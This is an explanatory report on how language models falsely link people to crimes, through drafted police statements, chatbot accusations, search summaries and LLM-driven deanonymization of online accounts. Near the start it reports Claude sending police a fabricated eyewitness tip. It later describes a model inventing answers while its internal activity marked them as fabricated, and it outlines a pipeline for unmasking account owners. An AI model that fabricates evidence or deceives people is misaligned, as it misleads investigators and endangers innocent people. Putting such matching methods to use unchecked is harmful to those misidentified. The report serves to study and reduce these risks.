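# Large language models and false links to suspects: how misidentification happens, how often, and what human review can catch

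## How language models come to connect people to investigations

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of the text a user gives it. Police and prosecutors use LLMs to search records, summarise case files and draft statements, and members of the public use them to ask about named people. Any of these uses can produce a false link, meaning a wrong connection between a person and a crime, record, account or piece of evidence.

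In July 2026, Claude, an LLM from the company Anthropic, submitted a false tip of this sort through PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website in Philadelphia where the public can send information about unsolved homicides. Claude had seen nobody, but it wrote the message as an eyewitness account, quoted by McGuigan (2026) in *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to US police website*: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" around a named street. A spam filter caught the message before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, more than eleven weeks after the model sent it. The tip named no one, but a sighting of "someone matching the description" would have supported a case against almost any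 suspect the detectives already had in mind.

### Why fluent text need not be true

An LLM builds its answer one word or word fragment at a time. It uses the text so far, called the context, to compute a probability for each word that might come next (Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales*). The program picks a word, adds it to the context and repeats the calculation. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, products that draft police reports also add some randomness to the choice to keep the prose from becoming formulaic. The same recording can therefore yield two different drafts.

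No step in this loop checks whether the sentence is true. Training makes a true continuation likely when many texts have repeated the fact, but for a private person or an incident from last night, the model has only the context and the general patterns of similar documents. Witness statements usually describe the people in them, so a description is a likely next sentence whether or not the witness gave one. This may explain an error in a trial at Hertfordshire Constabulary, where a tool named ADA drafted statements from interviews. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) reports that one draft described a woman as having average height and brown hair, although nobody in the interview had described her.

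People usually call such output a hallucination, meaning a factual claim that neither the source material nor real-world facts support. Evidence has to meet a stricter standard. Even if the woman in Hertfordshire did have brown hair, the sentence would be false as testimony because the witness never said it.

Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don't Let AI Do the Policing* that LLM output tends to look confident and coherent even when it is wrong. A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first searches a store of documents and puts the passages it finds into the context, often with citations. Calder and colleagues expect this to reduce hallucination but not eliminate it, because the search can fetch the wrong document and the model can misstate the right one. When the subject is a person, the wrong document may be an accurate one about someone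 else.

### Three kinds of false link

False links come in three kinds, which call for different checks:

- An invented fact about a real person. A chatbot, asked about a town councillor, answers that he went to prison for fraud, and there was never any such case.
- A true fact attached to the wrong person. A background summary gives one Daniel Reed the burglary conviction of another. (Where a shared or similar name is the cause, this is a namesake error.)
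- Invented evidence that points at someone. A draft statement contains a description the witness never gave, and a neighbour happens to fit it.

An officer who looks up the councillor's fraud conviction will find no record of it and should reject the claim. Looking up the burglary will turn up a real record that appears to confirm the claim, and only a date of birth or an address shows that it belongs to a different Daniel Reed. The invented description can't be checked in a public register, so somebody has to go back to the recording or, if there is none, ask the people who were in the room what they remember.

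### Where the models enter police work

Calder and colleagues divide the criminal process in England and Wales into eight stages, from community policing to probation, and list 15 tasks in the first four stages that LLM-based tools could plausibly take on within five years. The table compares these tasks with what Taka and colleagues, the government and others have reported about actual use. "Proposed" means that none of them names a trial of that task.

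| Stage | Task | Standing by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Community policing | Answer officers' policy questions from a document store | Similar tools exist; standing unclear |
| Intelligence | Summarise written reports | On trial |
| Intelligence | Summarise video | Tested at a workshop |
| Intelligence | Search video for a described person or object; redact text, images and video | In use, not necessarily with an LLM |
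| Intelligence | Summarise charts and other graphics | Proposed |
| Investigation | Transcribe interviews; translate transcripts | On trial |
| Investigation | Suggest interview questions; draft witness statements; extract key words; list the points still to prove | On trial |
| Investigation | Generate corroborating passages from several statements; fill in risk assessments | Proposed |
| Charging decision | Draft the police report that summarises the case | On trial |

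Generating corroborating passages deserves the most caution of the 15. The model has to find places where witnesses agree, and if it hallucinates an agreement, it would look to the reader as if a second witness had confirmed the account.

By December 2025, Taka and colleagues had found 58 AI tools of all types, 26 per cent of which generated content. Six months later, *The Use of Probabilistic AI in Law Enforcement* (Lawal, Kotsoglou and colleagues, 2026), a fuller report from the same project, covered 70. Northumbria University, which led the work, counted 27 of these as live and around 34 as on trial or in pilots. A project member told the civil liberties group Statewatch, for its publication *England and Wales*, that the generative share had reached 40 per cent. Some of the rise may be due to better mapping, since the first count relied on public documents and 16 interviews.

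The government also plans wider police use of AI. PoliceAI, a new national centre, is due to speed up case file assistants and pilot transcription and translation in its first year, according to the Home Office factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026). In July ministers added pilots of tools that automatically summarise digital evidence, which they hope to extend to every force in 2027 (*AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, 2026). Probation's case management system already has an LLM-based search that finds notes with a similar meaning despite different wording or misspellings, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026). Because that tool retrieves existing notes, it typically fails by missing a note or returning an irrelevant one, not by inventing one.

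Police in the United States can already buy tools that summarise a whole body of evidence. The Record's *Law enforcement is using AI to synthesize evidence* found at least a dozen agencies using one of them, TimePilot, which answers users' typed questions from the phone extractions, footage and reports that investigators have loaded. The maker of a rival tool, Truleo, said hundreds of departments had signed up. Jumana Musa of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told The Record she worries that an investigator who already has a theory will ask for the gun, the red sweatshirt and the blue car, and may never see the item in the file that points elsewhere.

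One argument for these tools is the volume of evidence. An average fraud case in England and Wales contains over four million documents, according to the government, more than any team will read. Calder and colleagues make the same argument about video. An automated search for a person on a bicycle may miss some frames, but if a manual search would take weeks, the realistic alternative is not searching at all. Officers also leave things out of statements when they work without software. Max Dorsey, a South Carolina sheriff who uses TimePilot on a conspiracy case, told The Record that he checks the source evidence before relying on an answer. Used this way, the tool supplies a lead, which is information that justifies further inquiry but not, by itself, an arrest.

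### From lead to plea

Suppose that a model summarises four reports of thefts and adds a description of the thief that none of the four contains.

At the intelligence stage, the mistake is one line in a summary. It has not yet affected anyone outside the police, and anyone who opens the four reports can remove it in minutes. But the summary is meant to save people from opening the reports, and an officer who takes over the case may have only the summary. A participant in the workshop run by Ogbonna and colleagues predicted that an error at this point "is just going to persist". West Midlands Police has already had to explain how an erroneous result about a football match from Microsoft's Copilot got into its decision-making on a ban on visiting fans.

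The description influences whose phone officers examine and what they ask the next witness. If they use further tools, each one works from the previous tool's output, and Northumbria University warns that errors can compound along such a chain. For example, if a transcription tool, a translation tool and a summariser each preserve a given detail 95 times in 100, and their failures are independent, the detail survives all three about 86 times in 100.

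Correcting an error also takes more work by this point. Hertfordshire found that it had to disclose every version of a statement its officers produced with ADA, which moved work from the officers to disclosure staff and prosecutors. A defence lawyer can use the differences between a draft with invented details and the corrected statement to suggest that a truthful witness changed her story. Calder and colleagues therefore count harm both when an added detail advances a weak case and when it undermines a sound one.

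The next step is the charging decision, which the police make in less serious cases and the Crown Prosecution Service makes in more serious ones. Prosecutors first apply an evidential test, deciding whether the reliable, admissible evidence gives a realistic prospect of conviction. They then decide whether the public interest calls for a prosecution. An invented description that matches the suspect bears directly on the evidential test, and a prosecutor who has only the police summary cannot tell that it was invented. Once the prosecution serves its evidence, the description can also affect the defence lawyer's advice about the strength of the case.

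The defence could cross-examine the witness at trial, but most cases end in a guilty plea. Ministry of Justice figures that Calder and colleagues cite put the share at 73 per cent in magistrates' courts and 61 per cent in the Crown Court. These figures don't show how often cases contain errors, and presumably most people who plead guilty did what the charge alleges. For the minority who did not, the plea removes the hearing at which the false detail was most likely to come out. The police summary can then form the basis of what the prosecution tells the sentencing court, and may later influence risk assessments, the choice of prison and parole. Correcting the error would have taken minutes at the start, but now requires reopening a conviction that the defendant accepted.

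American practice has the same weakness, perhaps in a more serious form. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, argues that the police report matters most in misdemeanours and minor felonies, where there is little further investigation and a grand jury plays a minimal role. The report shapes the charge, detention before trial and the plea bargain. TimePilot's maker advertises to prosecutors that its product cuts plea negotiations from 30 days to three on average. If true, this also leaves both sides less time to compare the summary with the footage.

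### Facial recognition, and how to count a wrong match

Facial recognition can also lead police to the wrong person. Live systems compare the image of one face with a watchlist of other faces and report whether any match, and they can pick the wrong person from the list. Some arrests that followed facial matches appear later in this report, with the evidence on human review. An LLM can name someone who is not on any list, and it can add that the person has a conviction or that a witness saw her nearby. A live facial recognition system cannot add such claims because it does not generate text. The distinction is less clear than it was, because newer LLMs accept images and can describe them in words.

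Whenever a system of either type attributes two things to the same person, its errors can be counted. For example, a tool might compare 1,000 pairs of records, 50 of which actually concern the same person.

| | Same person | Different people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool declares a match | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Tool declares no match | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of declared matches that are correct, here 40 out of 60, or 67 per cent. It is the figure that matters to somebody whose name is on the list of 60. Recall is the share of true matches that the tool finds, here 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent. The false match rate is the share of non-matching pairs that the tool wrongly declares a match, here 20 out of 950, or about 2 per cent. A supplier could truthfully advertise a false match rate of about 2 per cent for a tool that is wrong in one of every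 three matches it reports. This is possible because true matches are rare among the pairs, as the section on base rates explains.

Errors in summaries and statements are hard to count this way because, as Calder and colleagues point out, there is no agreed correct summary to compare with. Transcripts do have a standard measure, the word error rate, but it counts a sentence credited to the wrong speaker as several ordinary word errors. In an interview about a crime, that mistake may incriminate someone. One participant in Ogbonna and colleagues' workshop observed that a transcript with 80 per cent accuracy might lack only the ums and ahs, while the 5 per cent missing from a more accurate one could be the difference between an innocuous remark and a confession.

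## Invented accusations from a model's memory and from web search

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot whether Daniel Reed has ever been in trouble with the police. The answer can draw on the model's memory, meaning the patterns it learned in training, and on web pages the chatbot retrieves after the question is asked. Either source can lead to a false accusation, but the kinds of errors differ, and so do the people most at risk from them.

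### When a name looks familiar

Without search, a model responds in roughly three steps. It detects whether the name is familiar, brings up whatever it associates with the name and the question, and then either answers or abstains, meaning it declines to answer because the evidence is too weak.

Researchers traced these steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They looked for "features", patterns of activity in the network that correspond to something a person can name, such as sport or an unfamiliar name. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin (a name unfamiliar to the model) plays, a group of "can't answer" features was active and the model replied with an apology. These features appear to be on by default for any question, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. A question about Michael Jordan activated features for the basketball player. Those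 activated features for a known person and a known answer, which suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "basketball".

The researchers tested this account by switching on the "known answer" signal during the question about Batkin. The model then named a sport seemingly at random, in some cases chess. When they suppressed the signal during the question about Jordan, the model sometimes expressed uncertainty. But the account is incomplete. Turning up the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and the interventions generally had to be much stronger than the natural signals to have an effect.

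This arrangement can fail when the model recognizes a name but has not learned the answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, the model named a famous image recognition paper that other people wrote. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less prominent researcher. Karpathy's name was probably familiar enough to weaken the refusal, although the model could not recall any of his papers. When the researchers reduced the recognition signals, the refusal returned.

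If other models work in a similar way, celebrities are fairly safe because the model has plenty of true facts about them, and complete unknowns are fairly safe because the model still refuses to answer questions about them. People in between would be more exposed, including local reporters, councillors and musicians with a regional following. A private person who shares a name with somebody better known may also be exposed, since the question may give the model only the name.

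### Why guessing pays

Companies train chatbots to abstain when unsure, but earlier training makes them more likely to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain this effect mathematically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and none gave the right title or year.

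Their argument starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. Imagine a separate task in which the model has to sort statements such as "Daniel Reed was born on 4 May" into valid ones and errors. Half of the statements come from the training text, which Kalai and colleagues assume to be free of mistakes, and half are random errors. Any language model can do the sorting: it calls a statement valid if it gives that statement more than a certain probability. A model that almost never produced false statements would therefore have to be good at sorting true from false. Where the sorting is impossible, the model has to make errors. In symbols:

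error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text, and it is normally small after pretraining. The middle term is also small when a question has many wrong answers, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So if a model misclassifies 10 per cent of statements about birthdays, at least about 20 per cent of the birthdays it produces will be false.

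The question "What was Daniel Reed convicted of?" resembles the birthday question because it has many possible wrong answers. "Was he convicted?" has only one, so the middle term is about 1 and the bound is useless. Kalai and colleagues need separate theorems for such questions.

A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays and criminal records do not. For facts like these, an earlier result by Kalai and Santosh Vempala links the error rate to how often each fact appears in the training text. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of facts that appear only once indicates how many the text missed altogether. A minor court case probably gets one report in a local newspaper, if any, so the result suggests that models will often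 be wrong about ordinary people's records.

None of this makes false statements inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that always answered "I don't know" would never make one, and they cite several later training methods that reduce hallucination. They think hallucination persists because of how models are scored. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Guessing among four equally likely candidates therefore earns a quarter of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing. A model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty, and developers compete on these scores. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to stop penalising abstention, and they think adding a few more tests for hallucination will not be enough.

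How heavily should a test penalise a wrong answer? If it takes off one point, guessing among four candidates loses half a point on average, and answering pays only when the model is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. That may do for trivia, but it is far too lenient for accusations. If a false accusation does 19 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the model should answer only when it is at least 95 per cent likely to be right. (Whether a system's stated confidence deserves trust is a separate problem, taken up in the section on base rates.)

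### From association to accusation

Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, reported on criminal trials for years. In 2024 he typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot to see how the chatbot would pick up his articles. Copilot described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widowers. He had covered other people's trials for these crimes.

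In Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), computing lecturer Simon Thorne attributes the false accusations to statistical patterns in the training text. Bernklau's byline appeared on many reports of abuse, violence and fraud, so his name was most strongly associated with words about crimes. This is an inference, since Microsoft does not publish its training data, and Thorne writes only that the articles were "presumably" in it. Copilot also searches the web, so it could have retrieved the articles and confused the reporter with the defendants. German newspapers commonly shorten a defendant's surname to an initial, so Bernklau's may have been the only full name on the page.

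Under either explanation, the model retained Bernklau's association with the cases but not his role in them. He also fits the exposed group described above, because his name appeared often in print but he was rarely the subject of an article.

Models have given other people the wrong role in the same way. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ChatGPT accused a mayor of bribery and claimed that he had gone to prison, when he was the whistleblower. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT about a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group. ChatGPT accused Mark Walters, a radio host the journalist had not asked about, of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. Walters had never worked for the foundation and had nothing to do with the lawsuit, but his show promotes gun rights.

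An association is harder to find in a Norwegian case. ChatGPT falsely said that a man had killed two of his sons and was serving 21 years for it. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) recounts that the digital rights group noyb complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority, arguing that the output broke European rules on the accuracy of personal data. Twenty-one years is the longest fixed prison term Norwegian courts impose for murder. The detail makes the story more believable, but a model could have taken it from almost any report of a Norwegian murder trial.

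Being well known does not fully protect a person either. Robby Starbuck, a conservative American activist with a large following, sued Meta in 2025. He alleged that its Llama model had repeatedly generated false claims that he took part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 and was arrested, and that the company refused to correct this (complaint summarised in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). A model can have many facts about a person and still lack the one a user asks for, as happened with Karpathy's papers.

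Correcting these errors one by one does not work well. Microsoft gave Copilot a prepared answer for questions about Bernklau, which explains the mistake and clears him, but the next court reporter still has to discover the problem himself. According to Nieman Lab's article, a permanent repair would mean removing Bernklau's name from his own articles in the training text, and hallucinations are an unavoidable by-product of how these models work. Kalai and colleagues have the better argument that hallucinations are avoidable, because a model that abstains does not need its memory repaired. But the model would have to abstain on questions about people whose names it recognises, and refusal tends to fail in those cases.

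### What web search changes

OpenAI responded differently to the Norwegian case, by changing ChatGPT to search current news articles when it looks for information. This is retrieval-augmented generation, with the web as the store of documents.

Web search should remove many errors about people with some public record. The model no longer has to reconstruct a biography from memory, it can look up recent events, and the user often gets links. Someone who opens a link to an article by Martin Bernklau can see within seconds that he wrote it.

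Search also introduces errors that memory alone would not produce. Search engines match words, so a query for "Daniel Reed burglary" returns pages about every Daniel Reed connected to a burglary. If the model fails to recognise that the pages concern different men, often because they give no dates of birth, it makes a namesake error. The next section covers such errors in databases, where dates of birth are sometimes available. Search can also return false pages, and the model may repeat a rumour in the neutral tone of a reference work. When the search finds nothing useful, the model falls back on its memory and tends to guess. Kalai and colleagues state that their analysis also covers models with search.

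In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation confronted Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Nova Scotia, with an "AI Overview", the summary that Google often displays above its search results, and cancelled his concert. According to his court filing, reported by the radio station CKOM, the summary falsely stated that he had convictions for sexual assault, internet luring involving a child and assault causing bodily harm, and that he was on Canada's national sex offender registry. The First Nation later apologised to him publicly.

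MacIsaac sued Google in February 2026 for 1.5 million Canadian dollars, arguing that the Overview's design was defective and that Google should have known it could produce untrue statements. He dropped the suit that summer (Turtle Island News, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*). No court tested his claims (105.9 The Region), so none established how the convictions got into the summary. Either a mix-up with a namesake or an invention could have produced the text.

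The concert organisers had to decide how to respond to a specific and serious claim from a company they had reason to trust, and they acted much as a busy investigator might. They could not check one part of the claim, because only the police can search Canada's sex offender registry. In that respect, an invented conviction is less dangerous inside a police force than outside one, provided that an officer searches the registry before acting.

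### The hours after a shooting

Search is least reliable just after an event. The model's memory contains nothing about it, the first pages mix reporting with rumour, and many people want a suspect's name. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made several types of error after three shootings in 2025 and 2026.

On 29 June 2025 a gunman killed two firefighters in Coeur d'Alene, Idaho. The authorities identified the suspect as Wess Roley, aged 20, whom they found dead at the scene. *Grok made up details about Idaho shooting suspect Wess Roley* (Tuquero, 2025) found that Grok invented details when users asked about his background, and that screenshots of them spread widely. A national check of adult records showed no previous criminal record, and local authorities reported only minor dealings with him. Invented details can mislead an investigation even when the suspect is correctly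 identified, as Roley was, for instance by sending officers after associates the suspect never had.

In December 2025 gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah gathering on Bondi Beach in Sydney. Ahmed al Ahmed, a shop owner, tackled one of them and took his weapon. Grok repeatedly misidentified al Ahmed and amplified false claims about who the rescuer was, according to The Sydney Morning Herald's *Fake hero, wrong suspect* (2025). It also wrongly identified a photograph of him as one of an Israeli hostage held by Hamas, citing CNN and other credible media. Another reply described the genuine video of the struggle as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree and suggested it might be staged.

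These examples come from AFP's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025). The article also reports that Grok misidentified footage of the attack as footage of a tropical cyclone and corrected this only after a user pressed it to look again. Readers who had already moved on would not have seen the correction. The citation of CNN is more worrying for anyone who treats sources as a safeguard, because it attached a reputable outlet's name to a false claim, and a reader would have had to open the CNN article to find out.

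Al Ahmed was a rescuer, so he lost credit for what he did, but not his liberty. A system can misidentify a gunman from a photograph in the same way, because the error doesn't depend on what the person in the photograph did.

The third case began on 7 January 2026, when a masked agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement shot Renee Nicole Good in Minneapolis. Users gave Grok a still from an eyewitness video and asked it to remove the agent's mask, and it returned an image of a bare face. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that experts warned AI cannot reveal the face behind a mask. The mask hid the lower part of the agent's face, and Grok filled it in with plausible features. A false name, Steve Grove, spread online with the picture, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists people of that name among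 the victims.

Grok invented the part of the face that users wanted to see. A police artist's sketch is also a guess, but it is based on what a witness remembers. If an officer ran an image like Grok's through a facial recognition system, any match would be to someone who happened to resemble the invented features.

The mistakes in all three shootings came from Grok, whose replies on X are public, so journalists can read them. Mistakes that other chatbots make in private conversations mostly go unrecorded. The cases therefore cannot show whether Grok is worse than its competitors, or how often any chatbot names the wrong person.

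### Measured error rates

OpenAI used to publish results from PersonQA, an in-house test that asked models for facts about public figures. In April 2025 the company reported that o1, its older reasoning model, answered 47 per cent of the questions correctly and hallucinated on 16 per cent. The newer o3 attempted more answers, so both figures rose, to 59 per cent and 33 per cent respectively.

Those models are long out of date. AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, is a better guide to current ones. Models answer from memory. They gain a point for a correct answer, lose one for a wrong answer and get nothing for abstaining, and scores run from −100 to 100. When the test appeared in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones (Artificial Analysis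 (2025)). The current leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scores 67 at its highest setting, on a version from which Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy (Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026)). Leaked questions are unlikely to explain this very large improvement in one year, since scores on published and unpublished questions were almost identical across 86 models.

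Fable 5.2 answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly. Its net score is 67, so it must get about 12 per cent wrong, and the other 9 per cent or so must be abstentions and partial answers. Of the questions it does not answer correctly, it therefore gives a wrong answer to more than half. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. A version of Google's Gemini 4 has the lowest rate, at 4 per cent.

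A model can have a low hallucination rate without being useful. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, comes third on this measure with 8 per cent. It cannot hold much knowledge, so it presumably achieves this by declining most questions. The model with the highest net score is the sensible choice for a quiz, but a model that abstains more and is wrong less would be preferable for questions about whether somebody has committed a crime, even if officers complained that it was unhelpful.

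Newer models do not always abstain more often than older ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, compares the model with its predecessor, Mythos 5, on the published AA-Omniscience questions. The new model abstained less and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. As a result, its net score of 0.57 (where 1 is perfect) was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error. The same pattern appeared between o1 and o3, which were much less accurate models.

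In July, Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which another model, Claude Opus 5, confidently gave answers it was unsure of. For Mythos 5.1, the company used a tool that translates the network's internal activity into words, and found cases in which the model made something up while its internal activity marked the statement as fabricated. These cases came from conversations that monitoring had already flagged as concerning, mostly with an early version of the model, so they don't show how common this is. They do suggest that some inventions leave a trace that a developer could detect but a user, who sees only the text, could not.

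### People with little written about them

AA-Omniscience covers business, law, health, science and engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and software, but has no category for people. Its questions also have answers that the testers could look up, whereas most of what an investigator might ask about a private person has no public answer. The models cannot search during the test, so the figures do not apply to a chatbot that can. With search, error rates are probably lower for well-documented people, but could be lower or higher for people with common names.

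*PhantomBench* (2026) summarises several studies which found that the more rarely a subject, such as a private individual, appears in the training text, the more likely a model is to fabricate information about it. This seems to conflict with the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which an unfamiliar name kept the refusal switched on. The two findings are compatible if "rare" mostly means subjects that appear a few times in the training text. The model would then recognise the name but recall little about the person, as in Bernklau's case.

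One recent test did check whether a model would defame private persons. The developers of Apertus, an openly available Swiss model, ran the test before releasing version 1.5 (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026). They used a two-stage prompt designed to make the model invent a lawsuit. They also looked for answers that contained enough true detail to identify a real person but got the biography wrong. The model refused in the vast majority of cases. When it did answer, it added a disclaimer, or the text could not reasonably be linked to a real person.

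This is encouraging and fits the idea that unknown names are fairly safe. But the developers published no error rate, and they saw large differences between languages and between names. If results depend heavily on the name, an average over many names is a poor guide to the risk for any particular one.

To mark a model's answers about a private person's convictions, testers need to know the truth, but criminal records are closed to them. *PhantomBench* avoids a similar difficulty by asking about concepts that do not exist, so any confident description must be false. It finds that models treat these concepts much as they treat rare real ones. Testers could also ask about invented people, but an invented name may be wholly unfamiliar to the model, which is the easy case, or may happen to belong to a real person. Asking about volunteers would be more informative. Researchers could compare the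 answers with the volunteers' actual records, and could recruit some who share a name with a convicted offender and others who, like Bernklau, have written about crimes without committing any.

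## Matching records and accounts to a named person

Investigators often start with facts and want a name, unlike the chatbot users in the previous section, who started with a name. They may have an anonymous account that offers stolen bicycles for sale, or a custody record and a tenancy record that both mention a Daniel Reed. Deciding whether two records refer to the same person or organisation is called entity matching. Software for this existed long before LLMs, but it mostly needed tidy fields such as surname and date of birth. An LLM can also work from forum posts or case notes.

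### The four stages of a match

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into four stages: extracting features, searching for candidates, reasoning over a shortlist and scoring confidence. Suppose police want to know who runs the bicycle account. The candidate pool is everyone they consider, perhaps 10,000 local residents with public profiles.

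The model first summarises any details in an account's posts that might identify its owner, such as a town, a trade or a football club. It may misread a joke or attribute someone else's details to the owner. If he writes that his wife is on nights at the hospital again, the summary could wrongly describe him as a nurse. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) measured a similar error by having an LLM name the speakers in transcripts. In one group of disagreements with a human coder, 86 per cent of the model's names appeared elsewhere in the transcript, so the model had mostly attached a real name to the wrong speech. A reader can easily miss such an error because the name is genuine.

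To search the pool, the system converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then retrieves the candidates whose numbers are closest. This is fast enough for millions of people, but it can leave the right person off the shortlist. In one of Lermen and colleagues' tests, on Reddit users, the true match was among the 15 closest candidates only about 80 per cent of the time. For the other 20 per cent, the later stages could do no better than abstain, because every name on the shortlist was wrong. (The same happens if the culprit was never in the pool, a problem for the section on base rates.)

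An LLM next compares the shortlisted people with the account and picks one or none. A typical error is to treat a detail that several people share as if it identified one of them. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), two Claude models judged whether pairs of researchers with the same surname and first initial were the same person. Both models were highly confident about seven pairs, but one of these was two people named Kim with different given names, whose shared co-authors had misled both models. Brothers, flatmates and co-defendants could cause the same error in police records, because they share addresses, phones and associates. An LLM may also accept weaker evidence as a profile grows. *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* (2026) found this effect in company records (see the next section).

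Finally, the system gives the match a confidence score and reports it only if the score is above a chosen threshold. This works if right matches score higher than wrong ones. Lermen and colleagues found that the closeness of two embeddings was poor at separating right matches from wrong ones, and that scores from an LLM were better. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), by two economists at the US Federal Reserve, tested LLMs on comparing company names and addresses. Most scores fell near 0 or 100, so raising the threshold from 80 to 95 made little difference. Even a very high threshold may let errors through, because some wrong matches may also score close to 100.

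### Naming the person behind an account

Lermen and colleagues tested the whole process on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Each user had linked to their LinkedIn page from their profile. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an agent, an LLM that can run a series of web searches on its own. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstained on 86. Recall was 67 per cent and precision 90 per cent. An attempt cost between one and four dollars and took minutes, whereas a human investigator might need hours.

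This is an impressive result for an analyst who can check each name before anyone acts on it, but one in ten of the people the agent named had nothing to do with the account.

The agent relied on commercial search engines, which the researchers could not control, so they also built a closed test. They started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. For comparison, they adapted a 2008 method that had identified Netflix customers from their film ratings. The adapted version counts shared attributes, such as employers and programming languages, and gives rare ones more weight.

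| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Embedding search, then LLM reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Most of the gain at 99 per cent precision comes from the reasoning stage. The embeddings find people who look similar, and the LLM can then detect mismatches, such as a candidate who worked for the same company but in a different decade.

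A recall of 45.1 per cent means about 445 correct matches, and this precision allows only four or five wrong ones. One or two wrong matches made with high confidence can therefore move the threshold and change the recall considerably. This may be why recall was 33.0 per cent in a separate analysis in the same paper, which used the same pool and precision. Both figures are far above the older method's. They come from models released in late 2025, so current models probably find more matches.

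The separate analysis varied the size of the pool. At 90 per cent precision, the full system found 68.3 per cent of the true matches among 1,000 candidates and 55.2 per cent among 89,000. Embedding search alone fell from 47.6 to 26.6 per cent. The share of matches found drops by roughly nine percentage points for every tenfold increase in the pool. If that trend continued, the full system would find about 45 per cent in a pool of a million.

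The decline is gentle, but it depends on resetting the threshold for each pool. A larger pool contains more people who resemble the account's owner, so the researchers accepted fewer matches to keep precision at 90 per cent. They could do this because they knew the right answers. A police force that kept the threshold it had chosen for 1,000 people would probably get more wrong names from a larger pool, and without an answer key it might not notice.

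### Why known answers make the task easier

To mark a match right or wrong, researchers have to know who owns the account, which usually limits them to people who have revealed it themselves. People who link to their LinkedIn pages have little reason to hide their employers in their posts. In one study, researchers removed anything that would lead straight to the owner in a web search, but they left in universities, hobbies and the names of colleagues, which someone selling stolen bicycles would presumably be less likely to disclose.

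People who disclose more are much easier to match. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments about films into two artificial accounts per person and tried to reunite them. At 90 per cent precision, they correctly matched 3.1 per cent of users who mentioned only one film in both halves and 48.1 per cent of those who mentioned ten or more. The agent also did less well with 36 people who had posted on a Reddit forum about software careers. It named nine correctly and one wrongly, and did not name the other 26.

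Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall figures may be too high for ordinary accounts. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over, because a well-calibrated system, one whose stated confidence matches how often it is right, should not guess wrongly more often on harder profiles. Even if this is true, precision would fall. The agent gave a wrong name for 25 of the 338 Hacker News users, or 7.4 per cent. If it kept that rate on accounts where it could correctly identify only 25 per cent of the owners, 77 per cent of the names it gave would be right, down from 90. The rate also varied in the researchers' own tests. The agent gave wrong names for one of the 36 career posters and five of 25 academics on Reddit, although these samples are small.

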